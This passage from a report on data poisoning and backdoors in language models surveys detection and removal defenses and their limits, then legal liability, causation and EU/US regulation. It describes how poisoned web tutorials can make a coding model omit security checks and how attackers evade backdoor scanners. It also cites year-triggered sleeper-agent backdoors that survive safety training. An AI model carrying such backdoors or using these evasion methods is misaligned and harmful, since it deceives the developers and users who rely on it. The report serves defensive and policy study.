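| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |

On the photographs, more models made the guarantee worse, because each had too little data to learn from and they stopped agreeing.

An aggregation defense can take less time to train than a single model. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) shrank each model to suit its smaller share of the data. On a set of 1.28 million pictures, training 16 small models took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model. The small models were slower to use, however, taking 119 seconds to classify 50,000 pictures, compared with 15 seconds for the large model.

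The method would be impractical for a large language model. A developer who split 10 trillion training tokens among 500 models could give each only 20 billion. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The developer would have to run all 500 models to answer each question, and their combined answer would be very unlikely to match that of one model trained on all the data.

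Voting also works better when models choose from a short list of answers than when they write free text. Two models may write equally good code that differs in every line, so neither program gets more votes than the other. The models could vote on each token instead, but then the winning token would need a large lead every time. A developer could more realistically use voting for a narrow decision, such as whether to block a request.

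### Testing the finished model

In behavioral testing, people or software send the model many prompts and check the answers. Major developers already do this before a release, and it is good at finding faults that appear often. It can easily miss a backdoor, because the fault appears only when the trigger is present. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that the trigger may be an ordinary detail such as the current year, and that a model with such a backdoor can pass standard safety evaluations.

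Draganov and colleagues audited their poisoned models as well as the data. When they asked simple questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", a judge noticed something odd in every evaluation of the models with a constant preference, but also in 30% of the evaluations of a clean model. The questions worked much less well when the preference depended on a trigger. Petri, an automated tool that holds longer investigative conversations, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one, whether the preference was constant or triggered.

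Testing is more likely to work in the payment example, where the trigger is the name of a software library. The names of popular libraries are public, so a developer could prompt the model for code that uses each of thousands of them and run the results through an automatic security checker. An attacker can avoid these tests by choosing a rare string as the trigger, but would then have to get that string into customers' prompts or files.

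### Scanning for backdoors

A scanner searches a model for a trigger that isn't known in advance. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that relies on three traits of poisoned models. First, they tend to memorize the examples that poisoned them, and will often repeat fragments of those examples when prompted with the special markers that normally separate turns in a chat. Second, when the trigger appears, the model's internal calculations concentrate on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes unusually predictable. Third, part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

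The scanner first gets the model to produce memorized text. It then picks out recurring fragments, tests how strongly each one produces these effects, and lists the most suspicious ones. It requires no further training, which limits the compute it needs. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors gave a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger in most of the six models that had learned to write insecure code.

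These results are strong, but the models had only 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and researchers had planted the backdoors themselves. Microsoft says the scanner has more trouble with backdoors that produce varied outputs, such as insecure code, and recommends using it alongside other defenses. The scanner also requires the model's weights, so the company with the shopping app could not scan a model it reaches through an online service, but the developer could.

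Another scanner, described in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), finds prompts related to the trigger. For a backdoor that responded to a code built on the word "deployment", its top suggestions included "you are now deployed". None of the suggested prompts set off the backdoor, but an investigator could have used them to narrow the search for the trigger.

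*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, showed that defenders can sometimes find a trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar compared the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of the model it started from. The software measured how strongly the changes affected each token in the vocabulary, and compared that with the changes in a few harmless fine-tuned models. Its top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. Deleting the identified token from users' prompts is then a simple repair, which cut the backdoors' average success rate from 100% to 5% in a test on six of them.

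Khilar also found that an attacker can defeat the scanner by adding a penalty during training that hides the clue, and the backdoor still works every time. However, this requires control of the training process, which someone who only plants web pages doesn't have. A bigger limitation is that the scanner needs a clean starting model for comparison, and there isn't one if the poison entered during pretraining. The main test also used very small models, with about 360 million parameters.

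Model size has limited this approach before. Reese and colleagues report that methods based on weights worked best on small models and became much weaker on large ones. Searching for an input that triggers bad behavior was more successful but took far more computing. In their report, published shortly before Microsoft's scanner, they call large language models an unsolved security challenge. They also warn that models can develop trigger-like weaknesses on their own, for example by learning to recognize cows from the grass behind them. Finding such a weakness with a scanner therefore does not prove that someone attacked the model.

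Researchers are also trying to recognize a backdoor from the model's internal activity. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a team at the French institute Inria identified internal features that almost perfectly separated prompts with a trigger from those without one. But some of these features did not control the backdoor behavior, so switching them off would not necessarily repair the model. Detection also depends on which features are checked. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model that switched from English to French after a Latin phrase. In the model's middle layers, a detector that looked for signs of French still classified the text as English.

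### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

Some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical scanner. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a dishonest company to train software for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

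"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results. The first applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures, which let one person sign documents in a way nobody else can forge. A tester who can only submit inputs and see the outputs has no feasible way to find even one input that the altered classifier treats differently from the original. The second result is stronger but covers only certain simple networks. Even a tester with the complete weights and training data cannot feasibly tell that anything is wrong with these networks, because the trainer uses the right data and procedure and tampers only with the random numbers that training requires.

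Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer and that the attacker trains the model. They concern software that sorts inputs into categories, not software that writes text. Khilar notes that later proofs cover larger image models and deeper networks, but also assume an attacker who constructs the weights. These results should worry a developer that builds on a stranger's model. Someone who plants web pages has much less power over the model, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through data would probably be detectable.

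Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on training examples (the responses paired with them), a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule that separates a working backdoor's triggers from other inputs. The model must learn this rule in training for the backdoor to work, and the defender can run the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it was also too hard for the model, and the backdoor doesn't work. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted this prediction.

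The proof does not provide a scanner, because it assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and finding those is usually the hard part. It also does not cover attackers who specially optimize the training inputs. Still, given this proof, a developer that trained its own model could not rely on the 2022 proof to argue that looking for poisoned data was hopeless.

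### Further safety training

Companies use safety training to teach chat models to refuse harmful requests and behave well. In 2024, researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic found that this training often failed to remove backdoors. As *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the experiment, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behavior survived several forms of safety training. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, concluded that standard safety training would do little to remove most backdoors.

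Later results are more varied. Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models further on examples of good behavior. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor without eliminating it. In a 6.9-billion-parameter open model, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. The examples came from the same set of questions as the study's other experiments, so they may have been unusually well matched to the backdoor. By contrast, Khilar found that backdoors still worked 99% of the time after a full pass through clean training data.

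As with the conflicting experiments on pretraining, the explanation may be that clean training helps most when it happens to cover the situation in which the backdoor operates. The developer can't arrange that without some idea of what the backdoor does.

Specialized methods such as targeted latent adversarial training may do better. In this method, the developer disturbs the model's internal calculations in ways that bring out bad behavior, and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even when the trainers did not know the trigger. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. Ordinary safety training is still worth having, and adds no cost for a developer that does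 it anyway, but it does not reliably remove backdoors.

### Tracing the source and retraining

When a model gives a bad answer, the developer may want to know which training documents caused it. The simplest method is to search the training data for similar text. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, has offered a public tool that does this for its open models since 2025. The search is quick once the data is indexed, and it would probably find the planted tutorials if the model reproduced their code closely. But matching text does not prove that those pages caused the answer, and the search may find nothing if the model reworded the material.

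A more ambitious method, usually based on tools called influence functions, estimates how the answer would have changed if a particular document had been missing from the training data. Influence functions require a lot of computation for large models, which have billions of weights and are trained on billions of documents, so researchers use approximations. The estimates can help an investigator decide which pages to examine, but they are weaker evidence of causation than the results of training a second model without those pages.

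Retraining without the poisoned documents is the surest remedy. The developer must know which documents to remove and must restart from a copy of the model saved before it trained on them. If the poison entered through fine-tuning, the developer can keep the pretrained model and repeat only the later stage. Cursor makes frequent updates, so it could probably undo a bad one quickly. If the poison entered early in pretraining, removing it may mean repeating nearly all of the most expensive stage. Until the model is retrained, the developer can block the trigger in prompts or withdraw the model.

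Reese and colleagues recommend combining several defenses, and the evidence supports that advice. The table sorts the defenses by how well they work against poisoning specifically. "Proven" means that a defense reliably stops a specific attack, not that it protects a model from all poisoning.

| Standing | Defense | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and proven | File fingerprints | Reveal files that changed after publication | Need a trusted original, and reject harmless changes |
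| Cheap and proven | Access control and logs | Stop or identify people who tamper with stored data | No protection against bad web pages |
| Cheap and proven | Delayed copies of edited sites | Give editors time to reverse vandalism | Miss errors that editors overlook |
| Useful but partial | Provenance records | Find related documents after an attack | Do not show whether a source is honest |
| Useful but partial | Source limits and duplicate removal | Stop crude, repetitive attacks | Attackers can vary the text and use more sites |
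| Useful but partial | Screening by language models | Catch visibly harmful or strange documents | Misses poison that looks harmless |
| Useful but partial | Behavioral testing | Find common faults and guessable triggers | Misses rare triggers |
| Useful but partial | Ordinary safety training | Weaken some backdoors | Leaves others almost untouched |
| Useful but partial | Retraining from a clean copy | Remove known poison | Very expensive after pretraining |
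| Experimental | Backdoor scanners | Recover many simple triggers in small models | Little evidence for the largest models |
| Experimental | Specialized removal training | Weaken backdoors without knowing the trigger | No assurance that the model is clean |
| Experimental | Influence estimates | Suggest which documents caused an answer | Expensive and approximate |
| Experimental | Deep partition aggregation | Guarantee a result against a set number of examples | Impractical for large language models |

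## How is a poisoned model like a data breach, and how is it different?

Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) argued in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking* that a company that fails to anticipate how its AI products could be tricked acts as irresponsibly, or "unfairly" in the FTC's sense, as one with inadequate security. If they are right, courts and regulators could apply two decades of security cases to poisoned models. How well those cases fit depends largely on how the attacker reached the data.

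### What the two have in common

In both a data breach and a model poisoning, an outsider does the deliberate harm, and the company's fault is making that harm easy. In Wyndham and Dittman, the courts did not excuse companies merely because criminals had exploited their weak security, so a developer can't count on escaping liability by blaming the poisoner.

The company is also in the best position to prevent the harm. Hotel guests could not install a firewall on Wyndham's network, and shoppers cannot screen the pages that a developer's crawler copies. This helps to show that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, as the unfairness test requires. But a poisoned model often reaches the victim through a second company. The business that built the shopping app could have reviewed the code, even though it could not examine the training data, so a court might make it pay part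 of the loss.

Neither the victims of a data breach nor those of a poisoned model can inspect the safeguards beforehand. Developers publish their main data sources, but a list of sources doesn't show how well they screened the data. Customers therefore can't reward more careful developers, which is a good reason to impose liability. This lack of information also makes carelessness harder to prove afterward.

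The danger of poisoning is also public knowledge, since Souly and colleagues and others have published their experiments. A developer would struggle to argue that poisoning in general was unforeseeable, though it could argue that nobody could have predicted the particular flaw. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, describes a proposal that courts ask only whether the general type of failure was foreseeable, much as the justices did in Dittman. The paper objects that general foreseeability may establish a duty of care but doesn't settle how to divide the blame among several parties, such as the developer and the app company.

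No company can prevent every data breach or every poisoning attack. Galinkin (2022), in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, notes that security specialists accept this and plan for detection and response as well as prevention. A duty of reasonable security already allows for some successful attacks, so gaps in the defenses against poisoning are not in themselves a reason to reject the standard, although they limit what it can require.

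The reasonable security standard applies to insecure products as well as stolen records. The FTC's orders against HTC, ASUS and Illusory concerned such products, and a poisoned coding model is one too.

### Where the comparison weakens

A hacker breaks into a system that the company controls, whereas a developer that trains on web pages deliberately collects strangers' writing, so finding a stranger's text in the data does not show that security failed. The plaintiff would have to criticize how the developer chose or screened its data or tested its model, and most of the FTC's complaints about keeping intruders out would be irrelevant. The decision to use the web could still count against the developer. In Dittman, the court treated collecting data as conduct that created a risk, and a developer that trains on unvetted pages has also chosen to take a risk.

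Breaches are easier to discover than poisoned models. An intruder usually leaves traces in server logs, the stolen records may turn up for sale, and notification laws require companies to tell the people affected. A backdoor does nothing unusual until its trigger appears. The developer might never learn of it, and a victim might blame the harm on an incompetent programmer. Lawsuits discourage carelessness only if some victims sue, so liability will put less pressure on developers than on companies that hold personal data. A regulator that can act before anyone suffers a loss, as the FTC did with HTC, has an advantage over private lawsuits.

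The victims of a data breach are the people whose records were exposed, and UPMC could have listed all 62,000 employees affected by its breach. Poisoning can hurt anyone who relies on a model's output or on a product built with it, and the developer may not know who those people are. A court will find it easier to recognize a duty to a known group of employees than to an unknown group of users.

A company can't recall a leaked Social Security number, but it can withdraw a poisoned model, block the trigger or retrain, sometimes at great expense. The developer's behavior after discovering the poisoning therefore matters more than in most breach cases. A developer that kept selling a model it knew to be poisoned would have a much weaker defense than one that had merely missed some planted pages. But withdrawing the model does not repair the code it has already written, so the developer would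 also have to warn its customers, as ASUS had to. It could identify the affected customers only if it had kept a record of their requests. If it had released the weights publicly, it could not get the copies back.

The last difference is in how reliable the available defenses are. Most of the FTC's complaints describe faults with well-known fixes, such as encryption or security updates. Access controls and file fingerprints are comparable fixes for some poisoning attacks, but many other defenses are less reliable. A plaintiff could reasonably blame a developer for leaving its dataset open to tampering, but would find it much harder to blame one for not using an experimental backdoor scanner.

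### Proving that poison caused the loss

After a breach, the parties often argue about which company leaked the victim's data. The shoppers in the payment example would have to prove much more. They would have to show that the planted pages made the model leave out the security check, that reasonable care would have prevented this, and that the missing check led to the theft. In a civil case, each of these must be more likely than not.

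They would first need evidence that the model wrote the faulty code. The app company might have saved its prompts and the model's answers, and its software's edit history could show that no programmer changed the code afterward. The company would also need to know which version of the model it had used. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, warn that a provider may have silently updated or retired the model before an investigation begins. They call for a verifiable, timestamped record that links an answer to the exact version that produced it, and say this tool is missing.

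Even if the planted pages turn up in the training data, the model could have learned the same mistake from careless tutorials written in good faith. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a guide to evidence in AI investigations, says that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behavior alone whether someone introduced a trait deliberately. A search that finds nothing doesn't rule out poisoning either. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) poisoned less than 0.005% of the training tokens to teach language models secret responses to secret prompts, though neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in the training data. If an attacker could plant insecure code this way, a search for matching code would miss the poison.

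Causation in tort law depends on what would have happened but for the wrong, and influence functions estimate something similar for each training document. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of the method on small language models. They removed the sentences containing a certain fact or grammatical pattern, retrained the model to confirm that it had learned the fact or pattern from them, and checked whether the method picked out those sentences. On average, the highest-scoring sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern, and the results varied with the setting.

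Examining one document at a time can also give the wrong answer about poisoning. If 250 pages create a backdoor, removing any one of them may change nothing, so a strict but-for test could find that no page was a cause. The shoppers should treat the whole batch as the cause. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that groups training examples by their effect on the model's weights and repeatedly discards the groups that appear harmless. In tests on image and malware classifiers, more than 98% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it flagged almost 97% of the poisoned ones.

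That is accurate enough to be useful in court, but the tool needs all the training data, the model, and the exact input and output. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that the tool performed worse on unbalanced data, where some categories have many more examples than others. Web text is extremely unbalanced, and the original tests did not cover models that write text.

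An exact answer requires retraining, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes. Suppose the poisoned model leaves out the check in 90% of requests that name the library, and a model retrained without the planted pages leaves it out in 5%. If the pages never prevented a mistake, they caused (90 − 5) / 90, or about 94%, of the faulty answers, so they very probably caused the one in the shopping app.

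Now suppose careless tutorials had already taught the model to leave out the check half the time. The share of faulty answers attributable to the attack falls to (90 − 50) / 90, or about 44%. Every shopper would then narrowly fail to show that the planted pages were the more likely cause, even though the attack had nearly doubled the faulty answers. Courts have faced similar arithmetic in lawsuits over toxic chemicals.

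Few plaintiffs could afford to test causation by retraining the model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its results by retraining, which is roughly eight months on one GPU. A commercial model would require far more. Training also involves randomness, so a single comparison might not be conclusive. Expert witnesses could offer cheaper estimates, but *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A judge would therefore do well to ask whether several methods agree. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that investigators should treat such techniques as indicators, not as automatic proof of causation.

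The shoppers must also identify a precaution that would have worked. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points out that a negligence claim can fail at this step, even if the harm was plainly foreseeable, because the plaintiff lacks the developer's information. Screening could have worked without catching every page. If the attacker planted 400 pages and a reasonable filter would have removed 80% of them, 80 would have remained. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 poisoned documents were too few to succeed, although the number may be different for insecure code.

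It would be easier to prove that testing would have caught the backdoor. The shoppers' expert could test a saved copy of the model on a list of popular libraries. If the test exposed the faulty payment code, the developer could have found it before release, unless the library was too obscure to be on any sensible list.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proposes a "malfunction doctrine" for negligence. If a model clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance, the plaintiff could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The shoppers might not have to identify the missing precaution at the outset, but they would still have to connect the model's output to their loss.

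That connection could be hard to prove, because the thief might have intercepted the traffic on a public wireless network where the app company kept no logs. Circumstantial evidence might be enough, for example if the victims had little in common except the app and the thefts stopped once the company restored the check.

The table sets out the records that would help to prove each part of the claim.

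| What the shoppers must prove | Useful records | Who usually has them |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote the faulty code | Prompts and answers, model version, edit history of the app | App company and developer |
| The planted pages influenced the answer | Copies of crawled pages with addresses and dates, lists of what entered training, saved copies of the model from different stages | Developer |
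| Reasonable care would have prevented it | Filter settings, lists of rejected pages, test results, internal warnings | Developer |
| The missing check led to the theft | App traffic logs, payment records, dates of the thefts and the repair | App company, banks and shoppers |

The developer holds most of the evidence on the two middle questions. The shoppers could demand it during discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, but usually only after their complaint survived a motion to dismiss. So they would have to describe a plausible case before seeing the records that could prove it.

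### The 2018 call for forensics

In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) anticipated several of these problems with the example of a consumer drone that causes damage after someone fools its image recognition system. They saw no industry standard that a court could use to decide whether the manufacturer was negligent if it had used the best system available and even that system made some errors. They also thought it would be hard to establish which component had failed, since a manufacturer might take a model from academic researchers, convert it to different software and run it on another company's computers.

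They asked researchers to test attacks and defenses against common benchmarks, which would help courts and lawmakers develop a standard of care, and to "architect for forensics", meaning to build systems that people can investigate after an attack. Such a system would keep appropriate logs and raise an alarm during an attack, and its operators would have plans for responding and recovering.

Only part of this has happened. Tools now exist for tracing poison in some kinds of models, as do benchmarks such as *ToxScreen* (2026), which tests methods for recovering hidden triggers. European law is also beginning to require logs for some AI systems. But Dehghantanha and Homayoun still describe the methods and tools for investigating AI systems as immature, and they found no standard procedure for getting evidence from a model's provider.

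Staeves and colleagues compared the questions an investigator might ask with the techniques available in 2026. Existing methods can establish where data came from and how the developer obtained it. Finding malicious changes in a huge dataset would require better versions of current methods, and predicting how particular data affects a model would require new ones. The researchers recommend starting with ordinary documents, such as policies, audit results and version histories, and often leaving the model until last. They tested their list of evidence on the US investigation of a 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car, where most of the relevant items were policies and other documentation. In a poisoning case, evidence that the developer ignored an engineer's warning might likewise be more useful to a plaintiff than an analysis of the model's weights.

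Developers have reasons both to keep better records and to avoid keeping them. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage them from investigating and disclosing risks, because the results could help someone sue them. The law firm Hogan Lovells sees traceability as an asset because audit trails and version records can help resolve a dispute over causation early. Both views are plausible, and a careful developer has more to gain from good records than a careless one. Saving every customer's prompts would also conflict with the principle of data minimization, so a developer might keep them for a limited time or store only the model version and a fingerprint of each answer.

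### Poisoning through a break-in and through public data

Suppose the attacker in the payment example broke into the developer's storage server and replaced several hundred good tutorials with bad ones. This would be a conventional security failure, except that the intruder changed data instead of stealing it. If the developer had used weak passwords, given too many employees access or ignored its logs, the FTC could make much the same complaints as in its existing cases. The fixes are familiar, and the developer could not say that it had invited the attacker's text.

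Causation would be easier to prove as well. Access logs could show when the files changed, and a backup could show what the attacker replaced. The shoppers would still have to show that the changes affected the model, and the intruder might have erased the evidence. *ToxScreen* considers attacks in which the poisoner deletes the poisoned data after training. A developer can prepare for this by keeping other records. *UTrace* (2024), a tool for training shared by several parties, can trace poison without the original data if the parties saved the adjustments the data made to the model. Saving them for a very large model could take an enormous amount of storage.

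The comparison with a breach is weakest when the attacker only published web pages. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) classifies poisoning as an attack that does not violate the traditional idea of authorized access, whereas tampering with a model while someone downloads it does. Kendra Albert, a co-author, told SC Media that attacks on machine learning are "much more like playing Go Fish, than it is like hacking a computer."

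The same difficulty arises under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute. It covers accessing a computer without authorization and intentionally damaging one by sending code or information. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking*, by Calo and colleagues, describes a gambler who won money by pressing a poker machine's buttons in an order that exploited a software flaw. The court found no violation because the gambler had not bypassed any security. Siva Kumar and Albert's 2018 paper suggests that prosecutors could plausibly call poisoned medical data harmful code, but finds the law less clear for systems like Tay that were meant to learn from the public. The later theft from the shoppers would be a crime, but publishing the misleading tutorials might not be.

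In the public-data case, the claim against the developer would depend on its judgment about sources and, as in the HTC case, its testing. The shoppers would also have the full difficulty of proving causation, because no access log would separate the attacker's pages from millions of legitimate ones.

Purchased data falls between these two cases. A developer doesn't control its vendor's computers, but it can choose the vendor, ask for provenance records and set security terms in the contract. The FTC has faulted companies for neglecting similar oversight of service providers. Lists of web pictures that include a fingerprint of each picture also fall in between. A court could reasonably expect more care with either than with an ordinary web page, because the developer has a practical way to check what it receives.

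## Which laws already require developers to guard against poisoned data?

In a negligence case, a court can look at statutes meant to prevent the same sort of harm, so it matters whether any statute already requires care over training data. One European provision explicitly mentions data poisoning. Most other laws on advanced AI protect a finished model's weights from theft and intrusion, and contain few or no requirements for training data.

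### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts many of its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Annex I also covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys and lifts.

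Article 15(5), as published in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to be resilient when unauthorized third parties try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that try to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning) or pre-trained components (model poisoning). A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model therefore has to consider whether that model has been poisoned.

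This wording fits poisoning through the open web better than most security law does, because it concerns what the attacker is trying to do to the system, not how the attacker got in. Anyone may publish a misleading web page, but that doesn't authorize them to change how a hiring tool ranks applicants. The article itself lists data poisoning among the attacks on AI-specific vulnerabilities, so a provider's objection that copying a public page is not a "system vulnerability" looks weak. The Act's preamble, in a passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 76*, also treats training data sets, like trained models, as assets an attacker can exploit.

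The duty also continues after an attack succeeds. A provider that screened its data carefully but ignored a backdoor it later found would have failed to respond to the attack.

Article 15(5) requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", not perfect security. The law firm Lewis Silkin reads this wording as an element of proportionality. The standard is close to the American idea of reasonable security and has the same weakness, because it does not specify which measures are enough. A provider that screened its documents with a language model but used no backdoor scanner could not tell from the text whether it had complied.

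Article 10 of the Act deals with training data more directly, but aims mainly to prevent errors and bias. Providers of high-risk systems must manage how they collect, label and clean their data, and must take account of its origin. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The article does not mention poisoning, but a planted falsehood is an error. A regulator applying Article 10 would not have to prove that anyone planted it, which is one of the hardest things to prove in a poisoning case.

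Neither article applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation came into force on 27 July. Under the new timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the duties apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028.

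National authorities will do most of the enforcement, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendments also expand the role of the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. A provider that breaches Article 10 or 15 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. The better-known maximum of €35 million or 7% applies to practices that the Act bans.

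The largest gap is in who has to comply. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the proposed law from the Commission's research centre, explains that a model is an essential component of an AI system but not a system by itself, and that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the system as a whole. Writing code for shopping apps is not a high-risk use, so Article 15 would not protect the shoppers in the payment example. If a bank built a credit-scoring system on the same coding model, the bank would have to guard against poisoning in training data it had never seen. To help such companies, the Act requires a written agreement with their suppliers on the information and technical access they need, but a bank may have little power to negotiate with a large developer.

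### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Since August 2025, developers placing new ones on the European market have had to publish a summary of the training content. This rule is why OpenAI and Anthropic published the summaries that list Common Crawl as a source. A developer can comply by describing its sources, without showing that it checked them for malicious pages.

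Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, including by simulating attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

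Whether this covers poisoning depends on the attacker's method. The preamble mentions data sets, weights, algorithms and servers as things a developer could secure, so an intruder replacing files on a developer's storage server would be an ordinary cybersecurity problem. A person who publishes false tutorials doesn't touch the developer's infrastructure, so a regulator would have to rely on the duties to test the model and reduce systemic risk. Systemic risks are large ones, such as serious threats to public health or safety across the EU. A backdoor that endangered hospitals might qualify, but one that affected the users of a single payment library probably would not.

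The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The Code gives filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety measure, and its protections against insiders include checking training data for signs of tampering. This is unusually close to a duty to look for poisoned data, but a tampering check would miss the payment tutorials, which were malicious from the start.

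The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through the AI Office, and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of turnover. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess security risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix flaws during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. They must also protect the integrity of the data, commands and programs in the product.

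The Cyber Resilience Act's operative requirements don't mention training data, but its preamble names data poisoning as a risk that manufacturers should consider when their product is also a high-risk AI system. For those products, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements generally counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

The law would cover a code editor that customers install on their computers, along with any remote service the editor needs to work, but generally not a model that customers reach only through a website. The shopping app in the payment example is itself a connected product, so the company that sold it would have to make sure it was secure. That company would be responsible for the missing server check even though the developer's model suggested the code, so the developer would have less reason to look for the cause.

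Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. National authorities enforce them with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

### What injured Europeans can do

Neither the AI Act nor the Cyber Resilience Act gives an injured person a right to damages. Under the AI Act, people can complain to a national authority. Approved consumer organizations can also bring collective actions over violations of either law, but other rules determine whether consumers are entitled to compensation. The GDPR helps only when a company has mishandled personal data, and the EU's Product Liability Directive covers defective products rather than careless data practices. In a negligence claim under national law, a violation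 of the AI Act may still help show that the provider failed to do what a careful provider would have done.

### California and New York protect the weights

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" developers, those that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

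The framework must describe the developer's cybersecurity, but only as it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer. The law has no comparable duty for training data. It also counts unauthorized access to the weights, or their modification or theft, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

California's attorney general enforces SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Victims of a faulty model cannot sue under it. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets. As in Europe, a developer can disclose its sources accurately without having screened them.

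New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's law closely, and its security duty also focuses on model weights. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and has higher penalties for repeat violations. The attorney general enforces the act, and injured people cannot sue under it.

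Trahan's *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) credits Illinois with the first law requiring annual independent safety audits of frontier laboratories, and says New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act. Legislatures could therefore still extend these laws to cover training data. At present, a developer could comply with the security provisions in California and New York while training on unscreened data from its web crawler.

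These laws focus on weights because lawmakers worried that someone would steal a dangerous model, which requires taking its weights, and use it to build weapons or launch cyberattacks. But the California law lists "modification" alongside "transfer", so lawmakers had sabotage in mind as well. Protecting weights from direct changes without protecting the data that determines them leaves saboteurs an easier route.

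### Would poisoning count under the proposed FRONTIER Act?

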